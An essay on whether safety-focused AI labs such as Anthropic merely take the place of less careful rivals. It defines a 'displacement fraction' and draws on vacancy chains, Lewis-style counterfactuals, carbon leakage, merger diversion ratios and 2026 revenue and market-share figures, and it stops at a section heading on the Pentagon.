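# The ambiguous "slot" in arguments about what an AI lab replaces

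## The claim that another lab would take its place

A frontier lab is a developer whose best AI models are among the most capable available at the time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best-known examples. Some of the people who run and staff these companies are building advanced AI even though they believe it could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Anthropic is the usual example, because former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 with safety as the stated purpose, and because its leaders have published their reasons at length. A good part of their case is that if careful developers stayed out, careless ones would take their place.

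The claim that another lab would take its place is about a world nobody can observe. Anyone who says a lab makes AI safer or more dangerous is comparing the actual world with a baseline, which is the situation without the lab or without its action. The choice of baseline alone can decide the verdict. If another company would have trained much the same models for much the same customers at about the same time, the lab's existence changes little except how the work is done, but if nobody would have, the lab is responsible for all of the models' effects, good and bad.

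Defenders of safety-focused labs usually assume that another company would otherwise have taken their place, but they seldom say what it would have taken over. They speak of ground, places or the frontier. A neutral term is "slot", meaning whatever a lab holds that, on this view, another developer (the "successor") would hold in its absence.

### What the "ground" is

Anthropic's shortest statement of the case is in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, its AI model. *Claude's Constitution* grants that Anthropic's position is peculiar, since the company is building what it thinks might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does, the document says, it is better to have safety-focused developers at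 the frontier than "to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

Grammatically, "the ground" refers to the frontier. But the frontier in this sense is a level of capability, and many companies can be at the same level at once. One company's departure doesn't make room for another, as it would with land. So "the ground" must mean something that comes with being at the frontier and is scarce enough that another company gains it when one leaves.

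Anthropic's other writing suggests several candidates for what the ground is. A little further on, Askell and colleagues tie the company's mission to its sales: commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. The ground might then be customers, or it might be the influence that a leading company has. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the Anthropic essay they cite in support, instead gives the need for large models in safety research as the company's main reason for existing, so the ground would be access to those models. It argues that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how both change as models grow. The company also expects that, if future models are very dangerous, only work on large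 models could produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the alternative in yet another way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Here the ground seems to be control of the technology itself, and the baseline has changed too. If Anthropic alone had never existed, OpenAI and Google would still have been there, and it is hard to see how its absence would have put AI in the hands of an authoritarian government. The remark is much more plausible if every developer in the democracies abstains. That is a fair worry, but someone deciding whether to found, fund or join a single company needs a different comparison.

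Unlike the other arguments, the research argument can succeed even if no other lab would have filled the slot. If good safety work requires frontier models, a lab that does such work adds something either way. If another lab would have filled the slot, there is less harm to weigh against that benefit, because a lab that only takes another's place does not speed up AI development just by existing.

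### The argument in premises

Written out, the general replacement argument runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI is coming regardless of what this lab does.
2. Without this lab, another developer would hold its slot.
3. That developer would be less careful.
4. So the lab's existence lowers the risk.

"Powerful AI" has a fairly exact meaning here. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner across most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do through a computer. It works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and its developer can run millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He wrote in January 2026 that such a model might be only one or two years away, and he called humanity's passage through this period "inevitable". Askell and colleagues are more guarded, and begin their sentence with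 "if".

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) disputed the idea that technologies arrive whether people want them or not. She listed valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also stall for ordinary reasons, without any opposition. Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases are good evidence that new technologies are not always inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about AI, which several rich companies are already trying hard to develop. Grace was also writing in December 2022, before most of the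 present investment in AI.

Even if powerful AI is coming regardless, it does not follow that anyone would take Anthropic's slot, whatever that slot is. Powerful AI may be coming because OpenAI and Google are already building it. They have slots of their own, and they could build it while Anthropic's stayed empty. Arguments for safety-focused labs often move from the arrival of the technology to the replacement of the lab as though these were one claim. But replacement requires a developer to do more than it would otherwise have done, while the technology can arrive with only one determined developer.

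People also disagree about whether the successor would be less careful. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add, how well they can look inside a system, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. He rejects the idea that the risk is fixed. In 2023 Anthropic was already planning commitments to hold systems back in such cases, which became its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Amodei is right, it matters which lab holds the slot. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" when he left the industry in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). That is one man's judgement, but he had worked at both and evidently did not think they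 differed enough to excuse either.

Even if all three premises are true, holding the slot may not be the best use of a careful developer's effort. Grace built a simple model of this choice, in which two players divide their effort between safety and capability. One of them builds human-level AI first, and each benefits from part of the other's safety work. In her example, an AI built without adequate safety has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent spends nothing on safety. A player who works only on safety reduces their chance of being first from 50% to zero, and half of their safety work carries over to the opponent.

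In the model, this player should put everything into safety, because bringing the opponent halfway to full safety is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace suspects that most people would say the player should race. The model's result depends on the opponent using the player's research and on the player being able to do that research while behind. Anthropic denied the second condition in 2023, when it argued that the important work requires frontier models.

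### One more competitor

The opposing argument starts from the same fear. A new lab raises money that might not otherwise have gone to AI, trains people to build AI systems, buys chips, shows customers what the models can do, and gives rivals a reason to hurry in a race that was already too fast. Dangerous systems therefore arrive sooner, with less time for precautions, whatever the founders intended.

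Anthropic has never denied that this could happen. In 2023 it warned that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. It also warned that safety-motivated research could speed up deployment, a danger it wanted to avoid. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for developers to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention had time to keep up.

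The replacement argument applies to a lab's decision to slow down as well as to its existence, since a rival might take the lead if it slows. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed a petition for pacing AI development, told his colleagues and rivals that they must coordinate to slow down.

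Grace doubts that the labs' situation has this structure. To explain why, she compares three games in which two players each choose whether to build. Building lowers a player's payoff by one unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In what she calls the suicide race, if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both lose ten. In the third game, if either player builds, there is a 50% chance of ruin for both, and otherwise the arms race rules apply. One player's expected payoffs are as follows:

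| Game | Neither builds | Builds alone | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Mixed game, 50% chance of ruin | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, building is always the better choice, and in the suicide race it never is. In the mixed game, the best move is to hold back if the other player holds back (0 beats −1) and build if they build (−6 beats −10). On these payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of ruin is below 45%, and never when it is above 90%. Grace acknowledges that she made up the payoffs. She argues that a belief in serious danger can remove the incentive to race, so nobody should assume a race is under way merely because there are several players.

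The mixed game also assumes that the chance of ruin is 50% whether one player builds or two, which bears directly on the dispute about labs. Under this assumption, a player who cares only about avoiding ruin gains nothing by holding back while the other builds, because the other player fully replaces the risk they would have added. Holding back becomes very valuable if each builder instead brings an independent 50% chance of ruin. The chance of ruin is then 75% if both build and 50% if only one does, so holding back lowers it by 25 percentage points.

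### Four things a slot may be

The two arguments about labs diverge on the same question, whether a successor would step in. Suppose there are five frontier labs, including the one in dispute. If a successor would replace it, the world without that lab also has five, and it is wrong to call the lab one more competitor. Without a successor, that world has four, and the replacement argument fails even if powerful AI is coming and other developers are careless. Partial replacement is also possible, which is why a later measure, the displacement fraction, ranges from none to all.

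Knowing whether a lab replaces another would not settle whether it does good. A lab that replaces nobody might still do good by changing how its rivals behave, as Amodei hopes will happen in a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Replacing a rival exactly does no good if the new lab is no more careful. Still, both the replacement argument and its opposite need to specify what the successor is supposed to take over.

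The slot may mean at least four things. It may be a share of market revenue, in which case the successor is whoever sells to the lab's customers. It may be a place among the leading few developers, whose models the rest of the industry tries to match. It may be a share of researchers and chips, which other developers could hire and buy. It may also be a chance of building the first dangerous system, in which case replacement means somebody else's chance goes up.

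A person who moves between these without noticing commits the fallacy of equivocation, which means using one word in two senses within a single argument, so that the conclusion only appears to follow. Suppose the runner in third drops out of a race. Somebody will take her place, because the runner behind her moves up to third. It would be a mistake to conclude that somebody will take her place on the track, which now has one fewer runner.

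People can make the same mistake with the sentence "another lab would take its place." If Anthropic closed, many of its customers would buy from OpenAI or Google instead. Those two companies would have more revenue, and there would be one fewer frontier developer. The chance of a disaster could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on what the two companies did with the money.

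## What has to be true for a slot to exist

The forecast "Another lab would take its place" leaves out most of the information needed to check it. A complete version includes five things: the quantity the lab holds, the total it is part of, the successor, a date, and the change to the world the speaker is imagining. For example, if Anthropic had closed on 1 January 2026, OpenAI and Google would have gained nine-tenths of the revenue Anthropic actually earned by the end of the year, and customers would have spent the other tenth on something other than AI models. This forecast may well be wrong, but economists could use figures to argue about it.

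### The displacement fraction

One number can express how far a lab replaces others. The displacement fraction, *d*, is the amount that other developers lose because the lab exists, divided by the amount that the lab holds:

*d* = (others' holding without the lab − others' holding with it) / the lab's holding

Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year and its rivals together earn $40 billion. If the rivals would have earned $47 billion without it, the lab has taken $7 billion from them and brought $3 billion of new spending into the market, so *d* is 7/10, or 0.7. In general, a lab adds (1 − *d*) times its own holding to the total. The table varies only the guess about what the rivals would have earned without the lab.

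| Rivals' revenue without the lab ($bn) | *d* | Lab's effect on the total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.5 | −5 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 47 | 0.7 | +3 |
| 40 | 0 | +10 |
| 35 | −0.5 | +15 |

The slot fully exists when *d* is 1, because without the lab others would hold everything it now holds, and the lab is purely an addition when *d* is 0.

A negative *d* means that the lab's presence makes its rivals bigger, so a world without the lab would also lack some of their growth. Some critics of Anthropic suspect that it had this effect after its founders left OpenAI, because investors who saw a second serious contender became more willing to fund others, such as xAI and Inflection. Their opponents think the success of ChatGPT would have attracted that money anyway.

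A price war can push *d* above 1. Suppose one company sells an AI model and earns $100 million. A new lab wins half of its customers, and the competition pushes prices down by 30%, so each company now earns $35 million. The older company has lost $65 million to a rival that earns only $35 million, which makes *d* about 1.9. Measured in customers, *d* is exactly 1, because the new lab gained exactly the customers that the older company lost. The same event produces both figures, so a value of *d* is only meaningful if we know whether it is a fraction of revenue, customers or something else.

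Climate economists use a ratio of the same form as *d*, with countries that cut their emissions in place of a lab that closes. When one country cuts its emissions, factories and power stations abroad may emit more. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action, divided by the reduction inside them.

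The climate literature has cases all along the scale. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives an example of complete leakage, in which a Dutch policy cuts domestic emissions by a tonne, the Netherlands imports more electricity instead, and emissions elsewhere in the EU's carbon market rise by a tonne. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* describes a worst case in which emissions elsewhere rise by more than the original cut.

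*Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) shows how the ratio can fall below zero, using a model with two sectors and a fixed stock of capital. A carbon tax on one sector raises its prices and sends customers to the other, which pushes up emissions there. But the taxed sector also replaces carbon with capital, for instance by buying cleaner machinery, which leaves less capital for the untaxed sector. If that loss outweighs the gain in customers, the untaxed sector shrinks and emits less. A lab could conceivably have the same effect on its rivals if it cut back its work on more capable models while hiring more researchers and renting more chips for safety work, leaving fewer of both for the others.

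Researchers have also measured leakage. According to IISD's *Addressing Carbon Leakage*, a guide from a Canadian think tank, work at the International Monetary Fund and the OECD found average rates of 25% and 13%, based on how imports actually changed when carbon and energy prices rose in one country. At those rates, most of the emissions cut at home did not reappear abroad. The figure for AI labs might be far higher, since software crosses borders more easily than steel. It will also be harder to estimate, because the climate studies draw on many countries and many price changes, while only a handful of frontier labs exist and few have ever left the field. Even when a lab's own position is public or easy to estimate, as it often is, we can only guess what others would have held without it.

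Even a well-founded *d* doesn't identify the successor. A *d* of 0.8 could mean that one reckless rival would have gained nearly everything, or that ten careful ones would have shared it. The replacement argument assumes a less careful successor, so it depends on which of these is true.

### Why a total can look fixed

If the total is fixed, *d* must be 1. People treat totals as fixed because of arithmetic, scarcity or mere assumption, and only scarcity is a fact about the world.

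Some totals are fixed by definition. There is always exactly one third-best lab, provided there are at least three and no ties, and the probabilities of the possible outcomes sum to one. Percentage shares are also fixed in total. If a lab with 20% of the industry's revenue disappeared, the others' combined share would have to rise from 80% to 100%, so *d* would be 20/20, or 1. This would be true whether the lab's customers all went to rivals or all gave up on AI, even though *d* in dollars would be 0 in the second case. Percentage shares therefore can't be evidence of what the customers would do. A simple check is to imagine that half the developers in the industry go bankrupt. If the total is still one, or 100%, it doesn't measure the industry's size.

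Scarcity is different because *d* depends on the period considered. Factories can make only so many advanced AI chips this year, and a new factory takes years to build. If a lab cancels its order in June, other buyers will probably have the chips by December, and *d* for that year could be close to 1. But manufacturers build for the demand they expect, so over five years a lab's heavy orders help increase the supply. The lab's *d* might therefore be 0.95 over one year and 0.4 over five. Those numbers are invented, but one would expect *d* to be lower over longer periods in any industry that can expand. It also matters who counts as "others", because the chips might go to a bank or a weather service, which would do nothing to replace a frontier lab.

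No definition or physical limit sets how many dollars the world spends on AI models, yet people often talk about "the market" as though its size were settled and the labs were only dividing it up. If a lab didn't exist, some of its customers would pay a rival instead. Others might not, because they wanted that lab's product in particular or started using AI only because its salespeople called. It is reasonable to guess that most would switch, but that guess needs evidence, and the fact that market shares always add up to 100% doesn't support it.

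### The role and its holder

"The third-best lab would still exist" doesn't imply "a lab this capable would still exist." "The third-best lab" describes a role, as "the prime minister" does, and different companies could fill it in different circumstances. Suppose four labs score 100, 95, 90 and 60 on some test of their models. If the lab with 90 disappears, the one with 60 becomes third-best, and no lab scores 90. Some lab would be third by definition, but whether another company would have reached 90 depends on facts about researchers, money and chips.

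The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've." The first is safe, because somebody killed Kennedy. The second is a much bolder claim, because it requires that a second assassin was ready to act. Someone who thinks a lone gunman was responsible should accept the first and reject the second. Likewise, if Anthropic didn't build Claude, some other company did, because Claude exists. It doesn't follow that if Anthropic hadn't built Claude, another company would have built something as good.

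### Posts that outlast people

In some organisations a role survives its holder in fact, not just by definition. The sociologist Harrison White studied such roles, including those of Protestant clergy, in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970). When a pastor retires, the church is still there and the congregation still wants a sermon on Sunday, so it looks for a replacement. It may well take one from another church, which then has to look for its own. White called this a vacancy chain, because the vacancy passes from church to church in the opposite direction to the pastors. The chain ends when a newcomer takes the last empty post, or when a church closes or merges instead of hiring.

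White modelled these chains as Markov processes, in which the chance of each step depends only on where the vacancy is now. *Vacancy Chains and Equilibration* (1997) explains that sociologists who apply the idea focus on labour markets where each employer has exactly one senior worker, so that it is clear which post is empty.

*d* depends on how the chain ends. If a new seminary graduate takes the last vacant pulpit, there are as many working pastors as before, and *d* is 1. If the church at the end of the chain closes, there is one fewer working pastor, and *d* is 0, however many pastors moved along the way. Likewise, when a lab disappears, the number of labs recovers only if a new company enters, however many existing labs move up a rank.

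Long-lasting posts are common outside churches too. In *Vacancy Chains*, the economists Michael Elsby, Axel Gottfries, Ryan Michaels and David Ratner found that American workplaces frequently report no net change in employment, often for years, even though many of their workers quit. Their explanation is that a firm can choose how many people to plan for, but once it has built its operations around that number, it has to replace whoever leaves.

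Labs are a poor match for what the sociologist Aage Sørensen calls closed positions. In *Processes of Allocation to Open and Closed Positions in Social Structure* (1983), a position is closed when it becomes available only after its holder leaves. Closed positions have well-specified duties and firm links to the posts around them, and someone in authority decides who gets them. Open positions belong to a competitive market. Anyone can compete for them at any time, their number rises and falls with demand, and when the market is in balance "it makes little sense to speak of vacant positions." Sørensen treats open and closed as the ends of a continuum, with real labour markets in between.

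Frontier labs are near the open end. Nobody decided how many there should be or what each should do. xAI could start without waiting for another developer to leave, and a rival with a better model can win a lab's customers while the lab is still in business. Some things that labs hold are nearer the closed end, such as a government contract that only one supplier can have, or a data centre whose owner will want another tenant if the lab moves out.

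Even within companies, many roles do not outlast the people in them. *No Vacancies?* (2016) contrasts "job-pull" systems, in which managers fill posts as they become vacant, with "person-push" systems, in which they promote people who reach a certain standard, usually with little regard to vacancies. Law firms, investment banks and American universities tend to use person-push. When a project manager leaves a consulting firm with such a system, the firm may not hire another, and the remaining managers or junior consultants take on her work. In that case, *d* is close to 1 if we count projects but 0 if we count project managers. A lab's rivals could likewise absorb its customers without any new lab appearing.

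Some employers combine the two systems. From the 1940s to the 1980s, an assistant professor at Harvard needed both a good enough record and a vacant post to get tenure, and those who came up for tenure at the same time competed for the post. Reaching the frontier may be a little like that when chips are scarce. A company needs both the skill to build a leading model and chips that another lab hasn't already bought.

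The comparison with posts is weakest when someone founds a lab. *Vacancy chain length in a matching model* (Ando and Kitahara, 2026) distinguishes chains that begin when workers leave from chains that begin when employers add new positions. Founding a lab usually adds a position. If the founders had never started the lab, there would have been no vacancy for anyone to fill. When an established lab closes, however, it leaves behind customers, staff and chips for others to take on.

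### Which world without the lab

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if things had been different. On the standard account, which comes largely from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens. But worlds can be alike in many respects, and speakers choose which respects matter.

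Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, recalls the well-known example of whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in command in the Korean War. "It is right to say either, though not to say both together," Lewis writes. The answer depends on whether the speaker imagines Caesar with a modern general's knowledge or a Roman's.

Lewis thought that when people imagine what would have happened if something had been different, in everyday cases they usually keep the past as it was until shortly before the change, alter no more than they must, and let events run on according to the laws of nature. He did not regard this as a complete theory, since it can't handle suppositions that belong to no particular time, such as kangaroos having no tails. But it works well enough for a company with a founding date. In Anthropic's case, we take the world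 as it was in 2020, suppose that nobody started the company in 2021, and ask what would have come next.

By this procedure, a world without Anthropic should keep OpenAI as it was in 2020. Someone might argue instead that Anthropic's founders would have stayed at OpenAI only if it had been more careful, so a world without Anthropic must have a more careful OpenAI. Lewis calls this kind of reasoning back-tracking. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jim is too proud to ask Jack for help. One might say that if Jim did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and so Jack would help him. Lewis accepts that such claims can be true in a conversation that invites them, but ordinarily people keep the quarrel, and the same rule applies to OpenAI. Otherwise the baseline would include a more careful OpenAI without any evidence that one was ever likely.

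If Anthropic had never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, gone to Google or returned to universities, and none of these is obviously the smallest change. Lewis allows that there may be several ways to make the transition and no definite truth about the details, in which case the best estimate of *d* is a range. Adding a detail to the supposition can also reverse the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a match that would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. Similarly, "Without Anthropic there would be one frontier lab fewer" could be true, but no longer true if we also suppose that its founders had started a different company in 2022.

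Anyone imagining a world without Anthropic must also decide which later events to keep. If you turn down a bet on heads and the coin then comes up heads, most people would say that you would have won if you had taken the bet. That judgment keeps the result of the toss, even though the toss came after your refusal. Lewis's rules have trouble with this case. Some newer accounts handle it by keeping whatever did not depend on the change. By that standard, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 belongs in a world without Anthropic only if nothing Anthropic did affected OpenAI's decision to release it.

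Supposing that Anthropic closes today is different from supposing that it never existed. If it closed, everything it has done since 2021 would remain, including the research it has published, the engineers it has trained and any haste it has caused among its rivals. Its customers and staff could go elsewhere, so *d* might be high for both. A high *d* would be a fair point against someone who wants the company to shut down, but it would not show that founding the company was harmless.

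A pause removes even less. If a lab stops training more capable models for six months, it keeps its researchers, its chips and most of its customers. Rivals may overtake it without hiring any of its staff. For any change short of the lab's disappearance, the denominator has to be what the lab gives up rather than everything it has.

A single investment is smaller still, and people can argue about one without noticing that they are imagining different scenarios. Amazon agreed in 2023 to put billions of dollars into Anthropic. Suppose two people are asked whether the money would otherwise have gone to another AI lab. One imagines that Anthropic never existed and says no, because no independent company would have been close enough to OpenAI to be worth backing. The other imagines that Anthropic turned the money down and says Amazon would have found a different lab, or persuaded some of Anthropic's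 own researchers to start one.

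## A share of market revenue

Revenue is the easiest kind of slot to count, and economists already have a way to estimate who would otherwise get it. When two companies want to merge, competition authorities need to know how closely their products compete. If most people who gave up one product would buy the other, the merged company could raise the price of either and still keep many of the customers who switched. The authorities therefore estimate the diversion ratio, which is the share of a product's lost sales that goes to a given rival when the product becomes more expensive or disappears.

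### Where the customers would go

Suppose a lab has 100 customers, each paying $1 million a year, and then it closes. Some customers switch to rival labs at the same price, some download a free model and run it on their own computers, and some stop using AI.

| Where they go | Customers | New revenue for rival labs ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 40 | 40 |
| Rival B | 20 | 20 |
| A free model | 25 | 0 |
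| No AI model | 15 | 0 |

The diversion ratio is 40% to Rival A and 20% to Rival B, so the rivals gain $60 million of the lab's $100 million, and *d* is 0.6 measured in revenue. But 85 of the 100 customers still use somebody else's model, so *d* is 0.85 measured in users.

Diversion ratios and *d* can also differ because of prices. Suppose the two rivals already earned $400 million between them and, with a competitor gone, raise prices by 5% without losing any customers. They collect $63 million from the newcomers and an extra $20 million from their old customers. The same customers have gone to the same places, but *d* measured in revenue has risen from 0.6 to 0.83.

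Where customers go also depends on how the lab loses its sales. If it raises its prices slightly, the customers who care most about price leave first, and many of them may choose a free model. If it closes, even customers who strongly preferred its models have to go elsewhere, and they will probably want another of the best models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (August 2026) described customers using cheaper alternatives to the company's most powerful model. This is some evidence of how customers respond to price, but not much evidence of what they would do if Anthropic closed. Any who moved to a cheaper Claude model also remained Anthropic customers.

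Economists can sometimes observe what customers choose when a product becomes unavailable. In *An Experimental Approach to Merger Evaluation* (2013), Christopher Conlon and Julie Holland Mortimer removed popular snacks from vending machines and recorded what people bought instead. Nobody has run a similar experiment with Claude, withdrawing it for a few weeks to see where its users go.

### Stealing business and finding it

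A new company wins some of its sales from rivals, which economists call business stealing, and some from people who would not otherwise have bought, which they call market expansion. Measured in units sold, *d* is the share of the company's sales that comes from business stealing, and 1 − *d* is the share that comes from market expansion.

N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) how business stealing can bring too many companies into a market. A founder cares how much her company will earn, wherever the money comes from, but society gains only from what the company adds. When starting up is expensive, some founders will pay the cost mainly to win customers that existing companies would have served anyway.

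In their model, *N* identical companies each sell a quantity *q* at price *P*, and one more unit costs *c* to produce. Write *W* for the value that buyers get from the product, minus everything the companies spend. The effect of one more company is roughly

d*W*/d*N* = *π* + *N*(*P* − *c*) × d*q*/d*N*

(The d's in this formula denote derivatives, not the displacement fraction.) The first term, *π*, is the newcomer's profit. The second is the loss from business stealing. Each existing company sells a little less, so d*q*/d*N* is negative, and every lost sale was worth *P* − *c* more than it cost. Companies keep entering until *π* is close to zero, which leaves only the negative second term. The last company to enter therefore makes society poorer.

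In an invented example, buyers would take 100 million units of a product if it were free, and each dollar added to the price reduces that by a million units. Producing a unit costs nothing, but each company must spend $600 million to start. Two companies, each choosing its best output given the other's, sell 33.3 million units apiece at $33.33. When a third company enters, all three sell 25 million units apiece at $25. The newcomer takes in $625 million and keeps $25 million after its costs, so entering was worthwhile for its founder. But the older companies now sell 16.7 million fewer units in total, so only 8.3 million of the newcomer's 25 million units are additional. Society has spent $600 million to get additional units worth about $243 million to buyers.

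The newcomer's *d* is two-thirds when measured in units but about 1.6 when measured in revenue, because the price has fallen and the older companies have lost a combined $972 million.

Frontier AI has the costs that make this outcome likely. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) described very high fixed costs of training a model and very low costs of serving each additional user. They concluded that the market for the best models tends towards natural monopoly, in which a single company can supply everyone most cheaply. However, Mankiw and Whinston's result weakens when products differ. A newcomer that offers something buyers value and couldn't get before collects only part of that value, so there may be too few companies instead of too many. Frontier models do differ, and many customers pay for more than one.

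Economists count business stealing as waste, but on the replacement argument it is the whole purpose of a lab founded for the sake of safety. The lab takes customers from less careful companies and ideally adds none. For a critic who thinks a new lab makes the race worse, the problem is market expansion. But business stealing may also do harm. Vipra and Korinek point out that competition can push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, so a lab with a *d* of 1 could still make its rivals rush.

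### What the labs earn

The most detailed public accounts of an independent frontier lab are in Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the $1.2 billion of the same months in 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). For the third quarter, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue at about $17 billion and OpenAI's at $10 billion, each up by nearly half in three months.

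Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*, explained that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of revenue from some partner channels. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $20, the first method gives $100 and the second gives $80. The difference matters for Anthropic because, as Nolan reports, nearly half of its revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies also compete with Anthropic for users. If Anthropic closed and Google won some of its customers, Google would gain their payments but lose whatever it now earns from selling them Claude.

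Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a survey of the market by an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimates that companies' spending on using AI rose from $33 billion in 2025 to $177 billion by September 2026. It also estimates that 55% of the money came from new budgets and the rest from budgets for existing software or labour. The 55% compares AI with other spending, so it doesn't measure how the labs affect each other. For example, a company could open a new budget for AI and give it all to Anthropic, when it would otherwise have given it all to OpenAI.

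Estimates of market share differ widely. By Menlo Ventures' figures, Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on API access to models (an API lets a customer's software call a model) rose from 40% to 55% in a year. OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. A rival investment firm, a16z, estimated in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* that OpenAI led at the end of 2025, with about 56% of large companies' spending on models. a16z has invested in OpenAI.

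So each investor found the company it had backed in front. The surveys also asked different people, which may explain much of the gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a16z's sample as 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. An earlier Menlo Ventures survey drew on 150 technical leaders at AI startups and large enterprises, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025). It had Anthropic at 32% and OpenAI at 25% in mid-2025. Startups that build their products on a model probably buy differently from a bank that wants an assistant for its staff.

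Payment records avoid the problem of whom to ask, but they have their own bias. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, can see which of its customers paid an AI supplier in a given month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the sample as more than 85,000 American businesses. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's economist, reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid any AI supplier.

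The first two percentages add up to 85.4%, which is 28.6 points more than the share of businesses that pay anyone. So at least 28.6% of all the businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, and at least 64% of Anthropic's customers also pay OpenAI. Switching would be easy for those customers because they already have accounts and contracts with OpenAI, and their staff know its models.

That is probably the best evidence for a high *d* in revenue, but it has two weaknesses. A business that pays for both may want each for a different job, and might not move all its spending if one disappeared. Counting businesses also gives a bakery with one subscription the same weight as a software company that spends millions. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two labs' revenue from Ramp's customers, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of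 its revenue. A good estimate of *d* would therefore depend heavily on what a few hundred technology companies would do, and very little on the average customer.

### Why shares do not measure displacement

A company's falling market share can look like displacement even when its revenue is growing. In Menlo Ventures' survey, Google's share fell from 21% to 9%, so its revenue would still have risen if the total grew by more than a factor of 2.3. Menlo Ventures' total for all business spending on AI grew more than fivefold. If spending on direct access grew as fast, Google's revenue from it more than doubled. a16z likewise found that spending on all three leading providers grew strongly even as their shares shifted.

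Google's growth also doesn't show that Anthropic took nothing from it, because Google might have grown fivefold without Anthropic. Measuring displacement requires comparing Google's current revenue with what it would be if Anthropic didn't exist, rather than with Google's past revenue.

Anthropic earned 63% of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. If they were the only labs, that share would be the same whether OpenAI would have earned $27 billion without Anthropic (*d* = 1) or only the $10 billion it did earn (*d* = 0).

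Economists sometimes use market shares to estimate diversion roughly. They assume that if a product disappeared, its customers would switch to the remaining products in proportion to those products' shares. On Menlo Ventures' 2026 figures, 45% of spending goes to companies other than Anthropic, so OpenAI would receive 31/45 of Anthropic's sales, or 69%, Google would receive 20%, and the other suppliers would share the remaining 11%. This is a sensible first guess about who would gain most, but it can't show that *d* is 1, because it leaves out customers who would stop buying.

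The proportional guess is probably also wrong about open models, which anyone can download for free. Menlo Ventures estimates that they account for only 4% of spending but 19% of usage. If Anthropic's customers switched in proportion to usage rather than spending, many more would go to open models, and rival labs' revenue would rise by less.

A company's share also depends on what counts as the market. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four well-known totals for 2025, which range from $37 billion for American businesses' spending on generative AI to nearly $1.5 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). That is about 12% of the smallest total and 0.3% of the largest, so a writer can make the company look important or negligible and cite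 a respectable source either way.

### When the Pentagon changed supplier

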